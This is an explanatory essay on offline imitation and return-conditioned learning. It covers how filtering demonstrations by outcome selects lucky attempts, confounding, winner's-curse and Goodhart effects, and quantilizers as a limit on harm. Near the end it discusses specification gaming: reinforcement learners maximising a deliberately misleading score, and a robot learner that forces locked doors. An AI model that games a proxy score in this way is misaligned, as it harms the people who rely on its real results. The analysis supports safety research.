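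Copying successes can fail even in a deterministic task if good attempts are rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic example in which the better first move leads to a higher return only if the demonstrator follows it with a long run of good moves, which seldom happens. At every return the worse first move can reach, more recorded attempts began with that move than with the better one. The better move is more common only at the very highest returns, and finding attempts that good takes on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts for a task of H steps, or ten billion when H is 20. A method that learns action values from single steps doesn't need any complete good attempt, because it can combine steps from different attempts.

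They tested a similar problem in simulation. A point moves on a plane and earns 1 inside a goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere. The data come from a random walk, and a walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal and so has a negative total. The return-conditioned learners never achieved a positive return. When the reward instead increased smoothly towards the goal, they did well, though a value-learning method did better. Return-conditioning could beat value learning on small, high-quality data, as it did on a pen-handling task with 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, value learning's performance recovered.

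Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace part of this limit to the rule that the target must fall by exactly the reward received, which ties the learner to a single recorded attempt. In their small example, the recorded attempts return 80, 81 and 75, so the learner can reach 81 at best, although combining moves from different attempts would score higher. Their method drops the rule. At each step, it copies the action from whichever recorded attempt achieved the highest remaining return from the current state. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy that obeys the old rule, and they analyse how much data it needs, starting with deterministic environments.

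This remedy helps when good attempts are scarce, but in an environment with chance it can make the problem of luck worse, because the highest remaining return in the records may be a lucky one. In Yang and colleagues' example, that return is 100, and the learner would take the long shot.

### Copying across several goals

Some systems learn to reach many goals from the same records. They label each attempt with the outcome it happened to reach, then copy it as an example of how to reach that outcome. For example, an attempt that aimed for the garden and ended in the kitchen becomes a successful example of going to the kitchen.

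Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that, for any one goal, copying successes improves on the pooled behaviour in the records, which agrees with Russo's later result. But the pooled behaviour can be much worse than what the demonstrators did when pursuing that goal.

Suppose a delivery robot at a fork reaches the kitchen 80% of the time if it turns left and 20% of the time if it turns right, and otherwise ends up in the garden. Demonstrators sent to the kitchen always turn left, and those sent to the garden always turn right, so they succeed 80% of the time. Half of the pooled records are left turns. Of the attempts that ended in the kitchen, 80% turned left, so a learner that imitates those attempts turns left 80% of the time when sent there. It succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of its trips, compared with 80% for the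 demonstrators and 50% for a robot that copies the pooled turns. Collecting new data with this learner doesn't raise its success rate, because the pooled turns are again half left and half right.

In Eysenbach and colleagues' own example, the copied policies earn about 13% less than the originals. They also show that in some cases each repetition makes the policy worse. To correct this, they train a second model on the pooled behaviour, divide the copied policy by it, and multiply the result by the original policy for that goal. This removes the effect of pooling for the delivery robot, which then turns left every time.

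The remedy's median gain was only 3% on a published set of goal-reaching tasks, but it was 149% on versions with lopsided actions and 62% on versions with lopsided goals. The original tasks may have been accidentally easy because their data were close to evenly spread.

### Small datasets and lucky states

Russo's theorem concerns the policy that exact copying would produce from unlimited records. With few records, which actions appear among the successes depends on chance. Suppose one action succeeds 1% of the time and another 3%, and the records contain 50 attempts at each. In about one in twelve such datasets, only the worse action has any successes, so the learner always takes it. The learner then succeeds 1% of the time, compared with 2% for the policy that produced the records.

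Small datasets also affect a check that Russo proposes. Because the improvement equals the change in the policy, engineers could estimate it by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities, without running the new model. In 200 attempts at the arms with chances of 0.495 and 0.505, about 100 succeed, and by chance those successes might typically split 55 to 45. The measured change would then be 0.01, a hundred times the true 0.0001, and the worse arm would get the larger share almost as often as the better one. Russo leaves open how the check behaves in realistic training.

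A trained network also copies imperfectly. Russo limits the damage with a formula: if the network's imitation loss exceeds the ideal loss by Δ, its success rate differs from that of exact copying by at most √(M·Δ/2). M compares how often the learner visits a state with how often the successful records do, and takes the largest such ratio over all states. (Russo's main text prints this ratio the other way up, but his proof needs it in this form.)

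M matters because successful records contain luck the learner cannot reproduce. Suppose the mug stays level after half of grips and tilts after the rest, and that attempts succeed 90% of the time when the mug is level and 10% when it is tilted. Then the mug is level in 90% of the successful records. The learner will meet a tilted mug in half its attempts but sees one in only a tenth of its training examples, so M is 5. With Δ = 0.01, the formula allows the success rate to shift by up to 16 percentage points, compared with 7 if M were 1.

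In text generation M is always 1, because chance plays no part in which state follows an action. A language model's action is to add the next token (a word or part of a word), and the new state is the text with that token added. The successful records therefore show the states that the model will actually reach.

### When the demonstrator knew more than the learner

The guarantee also assumes that the learner sees everything the demonstrator used to decide. Suppose the robot arm's operators can feel whether a mug is dry, but the camera does not show it. Half the mugs are dry. A risky grip succeeds 90% of the time on a dry mug and 10% of the time on a wet one, while a safe grip succeeds 60% of the time on either. The operators use the risky grip on dry mugs and the safe grip on wet ones, so they succeed in 75% of their attempts.

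The learner cannot tell wet mugs from dry ones, so plain cloning uses each grip half the time on both. The risky grip then succeeds 50% of the time, and the learner succeeds in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55% of attempts. Among the operators' successes, the risky grip accounts for 0.45 out of 0.75, or 60%. A learner that copies only successes therefore succeeds in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 54% of attempts, slightly worse than plain cloning.

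Stricter selection lowers the learner's success rate further. The risky grip's recorded success rate is 90% and the average is 75%, so a filter that keeps only actions with a positive advantage would keep only the risky grip, and the learner would succeed 50% of the time. Without knowing about the water, the learner does best by always using the safe grip, which succeeds 60% of the time.

The missing information causes most of the drop from 75%, and the success filter adds only one point. The theorem's check does not detect the problem, because the action-influence in the records is 0.04, which predicts a rise from 75% to 78%. The records are accurate, and more of them would not help. The risky grip's 90% success rate comes from cases where an operator chose it for a dry mug, but the learner needs its success rate on mugs in general.

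The guarantee applies again if the learner collects its own attempts and copies the successful ones, because the learner then chose each grip using only the information available to it. In these records the risky grip succeeds 50% of the time, and the next round raises the learner's success rate from 54.0% to 54.4%.

Statisticians call such a hidden influence on both the choice and the result a confounder. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a driver can hear car horns but the learner's data contain only what the driver could see. In one version, the visual data are enough to reproduce the driver's decisions. In another, the learner's policies earn 0.5 on average, compared with the driver's 1. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give a test that distinguishes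 such cases using a diagram of which variables influence which. The test requires knowing or assuming what the demonstrators could perceive.

A learner can sometimes recover the missing information from the history of the attempt. If the operators always wipe a wet mug before gripping it, a learner that has the wiping in its input history can choose the right grip. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses the recorded history both to recover such information and to correct for influences that neither the expert nor the learner can see. In simulated control tasks, its method beat earlier methods designed for confounded data.

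History helps less when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that learners that use history and practise in the environment can eventually match the expert's average performance. This requires that the hidden condition becomes clear over time and that early mistakes are recoverable. Learners that train only on the expert's recordings struggle to do this. A learner that could lift the same mug repeatedly might try the risky grip once and find out whether the mug was dry. The operators never needed to test the mug, so their recordings would not show the learner how to do it.

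## Scoring actions by their average result

The gambling failures come from scoring an action by a single outcome. Scoring it by the average of its possible outcomes removes the luck before the actions are weighted. Researchers have found several ways to compute such an average from fixed records. These methods average over different chance events, so they suit different tasks.

Luck can affect a return through the starting conditions, the rewards, or the changes of state along the way. A courier may earn a lot one day because her addresses were close together, because a customer left a huge tip, or because a bridge that is usually shut was open. The bridge's effect is harder to remove than the tip's because it changes where she can go next, not only what she earns.

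### Lucky starts

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, remove the effect of luck in the starting state. They estimate V, the average return from each starting state, by linear regression on the records, then sample each attempt in proportion to exp((return − V)/β). If days with nearby addresses bring in $200 on average and days with distant ones $120, a nearby day that brings in $190 scores −10, while a distant day that brings in $140 scores +20.

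The weight applies to the whole attempt, and any offline learner can train on the reweighted data. In tests on simulated walking tasks, the data was 5% expert attempts and 95% random ones. Cloning with these weights scored 0.97 on a one-legged hopper and 1.03 on a two-legged walker, where 1 is expert performance. Cloning with equal weights scored 0.04 and 0.01.

However, we can learn little about luck from these gains. Weighting by the raw return worked about as well as subtracting V first, probably because every attempt in these tasks starts from nearly the same position.

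The theory behind the method also requires everything after the start to be deterministic. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample with one action that always yields a reward of 0.6 and another that yields 0 or 1 with equal chance. A filter that keeps rewards above 0.8 keeps only the records where the second action yielded 1. Those records average 1, but a policy that copies them averages 0.5. Subtracting V doesn't change this, because both actions start from the same state.

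They did test the method with some randomness, replacing the chosen action with a random one 10% of the time in three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Weighted sampling still beat equal sampling. But this noise is spread over many steps, so much of it evens out within an attempt, and none of the tasks includes a small chance of a large reward, like the lottery ticket.

A statistic they use to predict the gains has the same flaw. It is the average squared amount by which returns exceed their mean, with returns below the mean counted as zero. For a mixture of novices who always score 0 and experts who always score 1, it peaks at 0.148, when experts make a third of the attempts. A single policy that scores 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip gets 0.125, although its records contain no better behavior to copy.

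### Lucky rewards

The next method came from online advertising, where rewards are very noisy. In *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained programs that bid for advertising space on an Alibaba platform. Each attempt lasts one day. Every half hour the program sets a number that scales its bids, and its reward is the total value of the slots it wins before the next adjustment.

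Robust Trajectory Weighting trains a model to predict the reward from the state and the action, using squared error. The average minimizes squared error, so a well-trained model predicts the average reward for that state and action. The method replaces every recorded reward with the prediction and adds up the predictions to get a new return, R̄. It then subtracts the estimated value of the starting state from R̄ and divides the difference by that value, so that campaigns with large and small budgets become comparable. Each trajectory's weight rises exponentially with the result.

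The proof assumes that only the rewards are random and that a fixed policy produced each attempt. R̄ is then the true average return of the behaviour in that attempt. For attempts from the same starting state, the reweighted behaviour improves on the original by a positive multiple of

sum over pairs i, j of (w_i − w_j) · (R̄_i − R̄_j),

where w_i is the weight of attempt i. The weights rise with R̄, so no term can be negative. Weights based on raw returns lose this guarantee. A lucky attempt can have the larger weight and the smaller R̄, which makes its term negative.

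The assumption fails in real bidding because the number of slots on offer varies by chance, and so does the budget left after half an hour, which is part of the state. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulated market by raising the randomness in steps, from exactly 175 slots per period to anything between 50 and 300. Predicted rewards helped more as the randomness grew. At high randomness, weighting by raw rewards produced a worse policy than the one that had collected the data.

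They also tested the whole system on the live platform, in ten-day comparisons on 1,500 campaigns. It won 1.8% more value than the existing policy after the first round of training and 3.6% more after the fourth. That test included a new way of exploring bids, so it does not show how much the reward model contributed.

### Lucky changes of state

Averaging the rewards would remove the luck of the courier's tip but not the luck of the open bridge. A reward model would give the average earnings for a delivery across the river, so the courier would still get credit for reaching the other side. ESPER, which Paster and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a three-phase method that deals with this by grouping attempts according to what the decision-maker did.

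In the first phase, a clustering network reads an attempt and gives it a label. A second network uses the label to predict the attempt's actions, and a third uses the label and the history so far to predict the next state. Training pushes the clustering network toward labels that improve the action predictions and worsen the state predictions. A label that meant "the bridge will be open" would improve the state predictions, so training removes that information. Without the action predictor, the clustering network could give every attempt the same label, which would also reveal nothing about chance.

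In the second phase, a model learns the average return of each cluster. In the third, a policy trains as Decision Transformer does, except that the cluster's average return replaces the recorded return.

In the gambling task, one possible clustering gives each action its own cluster. Every copy of the gamble that sometimes pays 1 then gets the same average, −2.5, whether it won or lost. Only the sure action averages 1, so a learner that aims for 1 always takes it.

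ESPER's labels are meant to satisfy the condition, described earlier, for reaching a goal reliably by copying. In symbols, the learner reaches a goal z, such as a particular return or cluster label, every time if and only if

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, z)

throughout the attempt. When this holds, the attempts with label z look exactly like attempts that some policy would produce in the real environment. A return of 1 in the gambling task fails the condition, but a label that reveals only the action passes. ESPER then aims for the cluster's average return, which the policy should achieve on average but not in every attempt.

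The table gives each method's average score over three training runs. The maximum is 1.

| Task | ESPER | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.0 | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

In Connect Four, ESPER beats Decision Transformer by either of the paper's two conflicting figures for that method. Its lead over Conservative Q-Learning in 2048 is less certain, because the standard deviations across runs were 0.06 and 0.09. The researchers also tuned ESPER's main settings for each task, but took Conservative Q-Learning from a standard library.

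They also tested the mechanism more directly by training several versions of ESPER on the gambling task with different settings. The versions whose labels helped the state predictor earned less, as the theorem implies.

ESPER loses little performance when outcomes don't depend on luck. In a deterministic task, the history determines the next state, so the labels can't reveal any lucky outcomes and each attempt can have its own cluster. Each cluster's average is then the recorded return of its single attempt. Across nine simulated walking and running datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and Decision Transformer 62.7 in the researchers' own runs.

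### Labels that carry no luck

*Dichotomy of Control*, also from 2022, uses the same idea with a stricter rule. Yang and colleagues require that, given the history and the current action, the label carries no information about either the next state or the next reward. In symbols, the mutual information between the label and each of them must be zero. (Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another.)

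A second model predicts the average return for each label. To choose a behaviour, the method draws many candidate labels, predicts the return of each and acts on the one with the highest prediction. In their example of a 1% chance of 100 against a sure 10, the label for the long shot would have a predicted return of 1, so the method would choose the sure 10. They prove that the predicted return equals the return the policy earns, provided the records reflect the environment's true odds and training has no error.

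Yang and colleagues mainly set out to correct return-conditioned learners such as Decision Transformer. They also argue that existing methods that instead summarise an attempt's future in a label fall short, because they limit the total information the label carries about the future without separating actions from luck. A tight limit removes information about the actions, and a loose one lets in information about luck.

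ESPER does separate the two, but it faces different objections. One is that its theorem covers random changes of state but not random rewards. This seems to be more of a gap in the theory than in the algorithm. In ESPER's published pseudocode, the clustering network reads only states and actions, so a reward that isn't reflected in the state cannot influence the cluster label, and averaging over the cluster removes the reward's randomness.

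Another objection is that ESPER conditions on a cluster's average return, so the policy blends clusters that have the same average even if their behaviour is very different. By the logic of *Dichotomy of Control*, this should not lower the average return, because merging two labels that reveal nothing about chance gives a label that also reveals nothing about chance. But the operator cannot ask for one of the two behaviours, and a network that outputs a single compromise action may choose one that appears in neither cluster.

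Yang and colleagues also found the error that forced a correction to ESPER's theorem. For example, a learner picks two digits, each 0 or 1, and the state at the second choice does not record the first digit. A cluster contains equal numbers of the attempts 00 and 11. A learner that sees only the current state picks 0 and 1 equally often, so half of its attempts are 01 or 10, which are not in the cluster. A learner that remembers the first digit avoids this. Even a learner without memory still earns the average return predicted for its label if rewards and changes of state depend only on the current state and action.

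In a two-armed task where the better arm was rare in the records, *Dichotomy of Control* performed close to optimally, while copying successes chose each arm equally often. Another test used a frozen lake, a grid on which moves sometimes slip sideways. *Dichotomy of Control* and Decision Transformer did about equally well when 30% of the moves in the records were random, but at 70%, Decision Transformer barely beat plain cloning while *Dichotomy of Control* still learned reasonable policies. These tests did not include ESPER, so they do not show whether it or *Dichotomy of Control* is better in practice.

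### Averaging over chance but not over choice

Because each label describes a whole attempt, neither method can easily combine a good beginning from one attempt with a good ending from another. Yang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for their method. Learned action values make such combinations possible, but a learner that looks for the best recorded result has to avoid treating a lucky result as evidence of a good choice.

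Implicit Q-Learning (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) handles this with two kinds of average. It fits Q(s,a) by ordinary squared error to the reward plus the value of the next state, which averages over the chance outcomes that follow the action. It fits V(s) with the expectile loss described earlier, which weights V towards the better recorded actions. This weighting applies only to the choice of action, because Q has already averaged out the luck.

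In Wang and colleagues' example, arm 1 is a coin flip that makes up two thirds of the records, and arm 2 always gives 0.9. An expectile loss with κ = 0.9 on the raw payoffs cannot separate the two arms. Implicit Q-Learning first averages each arm's payoffs, which gives Q values of 0.5 and 0.9. Applying the same loss to these values gives V = 0.83, so the advantages are −0.33 for arm 1 and +0.07 for arm 2. With exponential weights at β = 0.1, the learner pulls arm 2 96% of the time, compared with 27% when the weights use recorded payoffs.

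The upward lean in V does not affect this result, because V is the same for both arms. The lean matters in longer tasks, where the value of the next state should reflect the best recorded way to continue.

Evidence from 2026 also favours average-based scores when chance strongly affects outcomes. In mobile-network tests by Helson and colleagues, Decision Transformer performed far better under radio fading when given a critic's estimate of expected return.

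### What the average costs

All these methods avoid errors from luck but introduce errors from a learned model. ESPER needs a decent model of how the environment changes, and Paster and colleagues warn that its clustering may fail where nobody can train one. They add that ESPER trains two networks against each other, which is sensitive to settings and can produce different clusters in different runs. *Dichotomy of Control* chooses the label with the highest predicted return, so it favours labels whose returns the model has overestimated.

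A model can also fit the records too closely or too loosely. If the reward model in Robust Trajectory Weighting is flexible enough to reproduce every recorded reward, its estimates still include the effects of luck. Implicit Q-Learning has the same problem when each action appears once, because the mean of one result is that result. If the model is too rigid, it may not distinguish good actions from bad ones. In the mug example, a model that cannot distinguish the rim grip from the handle grip gives both a value of 0.5, so the learner does plain cloning.

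With enough similar examples, weighting by a learned average is clearly better than weighting by recorded payoffs. At β = 0.1, recorded payoffs raise the coin-flip arm's effective score from 0.50 to 0.93. A learned average would have to overrate that arm by 0.43 to cause the same error, and the plain average of 100 pulls is typically off by about 0.05.

A robot with a camera almost never sees the same state twice, so the error could be far larger than 0.05, and it can't be measured by counting pulls. That may be why the robot-control method in *Beyond Policy Alignment* uses realised returns instead. This is reasonable when the robot's surroundings are predictable, because luck may then distort the scores less than the critic's error would.

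## Why the top-scoring demonstrations are worse than they look

Averaging reduces the error in a demonstration's score but rarely removes it. A filter that keeps the highest scores therefore selects some demonstrations because they are good and others because their scores are too high. As a result, the top-ranked demonstrations are overrated on average, which economists call the winner's curse.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. A manager who believes that estimate will get 0.85 less than expected, on average. With 100 such options,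 the highest estimate averages 2.51.

The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. If their true values are 1 apart, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. (The 2006 article gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for options 1 apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”*, traced the mistake to their simulation.)

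### When every score is equally noisy

Keeping the top k percent of demonstrations has the same effect. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score adds an independent normal error, also with variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 10% of demonstrations have an average score of 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48.

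A demonstration's score is the sum of its quality and an error. Both come from the same distribution, so each is expected to make up half the score, and a demonstration with score m has an expected quality of m/2. The top 10% have an average score of 2.48, so on average their quality is 1.24 and the other 1.24 is error.

When the two variances differ, the expected quality is r · m, where

r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

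Statisticians call r the reliability of the score. Here it is 0.5.

| Demonstrations kept | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |

The demonstrations' actual quality is half the figure in the middle column. But each stricter cutoff still gives the learner better behaviour to copy, so the only reason to stop tightening the cutoff is that too few examples remain.

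Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant list four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: choosing items by an imperfect measure also chooses them for the measure's error.
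- Extremal: selection reaches extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- Causal: the person using the measure acts in a way that breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who simply changes the grades.
- Adversarial: other people with different goals exploit the measure.

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal effects, so they can occur even when filtering old recordings. Adversarial effects can arise earlier, during recording, if the operators knew how their demonstrations would be scored and tried to raise their scores.

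*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional kind is an example of Goodhart's law, since the original law doesn't seem to be about this and any definition broad enough to include it is very broad. The table supports the objection, because the relationship between score and quality doesn't break down, and a score of m means an expected quality of m/2 at every cutoff. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this kind as the easiest to correct, since Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is to multiply the score by r. The correction is harder when reliability varies between demonstrations.

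### When some scores are noisier than others

Suppose half the demonstrations come from steady operators and half from erratic ones. The steady operators' demonstrations have quality 1, and their score errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The erratic operators' demonstrations have quality 0, and their score errors have a standard deviation of 3. Because the qualities are 1 and 0, the average quality of the demonstrations that pass a cutoff equals the share from steady operators.

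| Cutoff | Demonstrations kept | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 74% | 1.49 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 43% | 2.11 | 0.58 |
| 1.2 | 34% | 2.37 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 14% | 3.66 | 0.08 |

A cutoff of 0 removes half of the erratic demonstrations and only 2% of the steady ones. A cutoff of 2 is two standard deviations above a steady operator's average, so only 2% of the steady demonstrations pass, while 25% of the erratic ones do. The best cutoff keeps about 70% of the data and gives an average quality of 0.67. Any filter that keeps less than 34% of the data is worse than no filter. The average score rises with each higher cutoff in the table, so, as in the 100-arm threshold example, the engineer can't tell from the filtered data when quality starts to fall.

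The pattern is clearer at individual scores. A demonstration that scores 1 has an 86% chance of coming from a steady operator, but the chance falls to 50% at a score of 2 and 0.3% at a score of 3. The highest-scoring demonstrations are therefore not the most trustworthy. Keeping only demonstrations that score between 0 and 2 gives an average quality of 0.79, which is higher than any single cutoff can achieve.

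Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that the most successful people, like the top-scoring demonstrations, can be worse than they look. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains the model, in which a person's result depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success, as when radio stations play a song because it is already popular. In the model, people differ less in merit than in the strength of this feedback. Strong feedback can turn a little early luck into an enormous result, so the very top performers tend to be those with the strongest feedback, while the performers just below them have the highest expected merit.

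Liu and Tsay also describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that had a top-20 single could expect their next one to reach only about 40 to 45. Acts that had charted between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. If all positions were equally noisy, top acts would still fall back, but they would be expected to stay ahead of acts that had charted lower. The reversal is therefore decent evidence for unequal noise, although a chart position is only an indirect measure of merit.

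In another model that Liu and Tsay review, published by James March in 1991, firms compete for the top position, and their results follow normal distributions with different means and variances. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. By the same logic, a larger dataset doesn't help, and the single best demonstration out of a million deserves less trust than the best out of ten. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) similarly find that a forecaster's correct prediction of a big hit can be a sign of poor judgment, because someone who often makes wild predictions has more chances to be right about a rare event.

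### When extreme errors are common

Strict selection can also fail when all scores are equally noisy, if very large errors are common enough. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1. A firm's performance was its skill plus an error that never changed. Each round, the simulation replaced the worst-performing 10% with new firms. When the errors followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When they followed a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. Firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

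A firm with skill 0 survives if its error is above the cutoff c, while a firm with skill 1 survives if its error is above c − 1. The error's hazard function h(x) is the rate at which errors that have reached x stop there. Raising the cutoff slightly removes surviving unskilled firms at the rate h(c) and surviving skilled firms at the rate h(c − 1), so the share of skilled firms among the survivors rises only while h(c) is greater than h(c − 1).

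For normal errors the hazard always increases, so stricter selection always helps. For the Cauchy, log-normal and Pareto distributions it eventually decreases, and stricter selection then hurts. This table gives the share of skilled firms among those above a cutoff, starting from 50%. (The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1.)

| Firms kept | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
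| Top 38% | 74% | 67% |
| Top 20% | 82% | 63% |
| Top 3% | 92% | 52% |

Denrell and colleagues prove that the share returns to its starting value if and only if the errors have a "long tail", meaning that an error known to exceed some very high level almost certainly exceeds that level plus one too. One unit of skill then makes almost no difference to who passes.

The share in the Cauchy column cannot fall below 50%, because a better demonstration needs less luck to pass a cutoff. If the errors have the same distribution at every level of quality, the chance of passing never goes down as quality goes up, so the demonstrations that pass are at least as good on average as the whole set. Filtering can do worse than plain cloning only when the errors depend on quality, as they do for the erratic operators.

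El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out the effect of different error distributions when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, selection helps up to a point and then has no further effect. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. A demonstration of quality g passes a cutoff m, for any m above 1, with probability

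exp(−2(m − g)) = exp(−2m) · exp(2g).

Average quality reaches 0.66 when 43% of the demonstrations are left. Raising the threshold m further multiplies every demonstration's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of quality among those that pass stays the same. With power-law errors, where the chance of exceeding a large value x falls as a power of x, average quality rises with m and then drops sharply to its unfiltered level.

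Under one rule of thumb, a filter should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, a filter could keep about the top half, and keeping only the top 1% would require 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious when errors are normally distributed. In the equal-noise example the correlation is 0.71, so under the rule no filtering would be allowed, yet every stricter cutoff improved the data.

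The rule can also be too cautious for power-law errors. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, quality and error both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, but the harm appears only when the filter keeps about one candidate in four million. Few sets of demonstrations are large enough to filter that strictly.

Errors that depend on quality are more dangerous than errors that don't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail for worse candidates. In this case, the average quality of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

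El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program shows. They drew 100,000 versions of the program at random and scored each one with a model that underestimated this drift. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction. The best version had a true value of 56,539, but the highest-scoring one had a true value of only 986. The example is very simple, and they do not present it as strong evidence about real systems. It does show that the top-scoring candidate can be poor even when the overall correlation is high.

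*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where optimising a proxy becomes harmful, so developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Engineers who filter demonstrations have an easier problem, because they can only choose from what people or programs have already done.

### How much damage a filter can do

A filter that keeps a fraction q of the recorded actions can make any one of them at most 1/q times as common. Suppose D(a) is the share of action a in the records. If every copy of a passes the filter, its new share is D(a)/q, and if some copies fail, the share is smaller. Now let C(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the damage an action does on average. After filtering, the average cost is at most

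sum over a of [D(a)/q] · C(a) = (1/q) × the average cost in the records.

Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of actions can make harmful ones at most ten times as common, however badly the score ranks the actions. If one recorded action in 1,000 breaks something, at most one in 100 of the top 10% does.

The bound comes from Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a set of ordinary actions, instead of picking the highest-scoring one, to get some of the benefit of the score without trusting it completely. Taylor also proved that no other selection method gives a better score for the same limit on harm. The argument extends to weights other than 0 and 1, where an action's share can grow by at most a factor of the largest weight divided by the average weight.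 If the largest weight is 20 and the average is 2, no action can become more than ten times as common.

The bound is useful for rare disasters but almost useless for mediocre demonstrations, which are common. In the example with the erratic operators, a filter that keeps 14% of demonstrations raises the share of bad ones from 50% to 92%. The bound allows that share to rise more than sevenfold, so it would not have ruled out 100%.

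The bound also applies separately in each state, which is easy to miss when the filter selects whole attempts. Suppose a delivery robot finds a door open half the time and always delivers its parcel. When the door is locked, the operator gives up in 99 of 100 attempts, and in the remaining one forces the door, delivers the parcel and breaks the lock. In 10,000 attempts, the robot breaks 50 locks. A filter that keeps successful deliveries keeps 5,050 attempts, about half, and the share of attempts with a broken lock rises from 0.5% to about 1%, which is consistent with the bound.

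Every kept example of a locked door shows the robot forcing it. The learner will therefore force every locked door and break the lock in half of its attempts, 100 times as often as the operators did. The filter kept half of all attempts but only 1% of those with a locked door, so in that state it can make a behavior up to 100 times as common. An engineer can avoid this by checking what fraction the filter keeps in each kind of situation.

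A policy that makes many decisions in a row can also exceed the overall bound. If a filter keeps half the actions at each of ten steps, the limit for the whole sequence is 2^10, or 1,024. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that their safety depends on the set of actions they start from.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers imitating only the top-scoring demonstrations, and splits each one's true value into its measured score and a part the score misses. If the missing part is never positive and lowers true value by k on average across all demonstrations, it lowers the average value of the top-scoring fraction q by at most k/q. With k = 0.1, the top 10% lose at most 1 on average. This guarantee fails if the missing part can also be a benefit of any size, because hidden benefits in some demonstrations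 could offset severe hidden harms in others, and the filter might keep only the harmful ones.

Carey tested this on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately misleading score. In a hopping task, the score was how far the robot leaned forward, while the true goal was to stay up and move ahead. On all three tasks, policies that copied the top-scoring human attempts beat reinforcement learners trained to maximise the score, but they did not consistently beat plain cloning. On the hopping task, copying the top 1% of 3,835 attempts did much better than cloning, but milder filters hardly helped. On the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball, filtering did somewhat worse than cloning. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, so the bound does not explain why filtering helped on the hopping task.

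### Correcting the ranking

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on its reliability. The corrected score is

average quality + r × (score − average quality).

According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2007 article on the same problem, both articles use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the average and the reliability from the data.

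This adjustment, called shrinkage, corrects the engineer's expectations. In the equal-noise example, it turns the 2.48 into 1.24. But when every score has the same r, the order stays the same, so the same demonstrations make the top 10% and the learner copies the same behaviour. With exponential weights, multiplying every score by r is the same as dividing β by r, which the engineer could have done without shrinkage.

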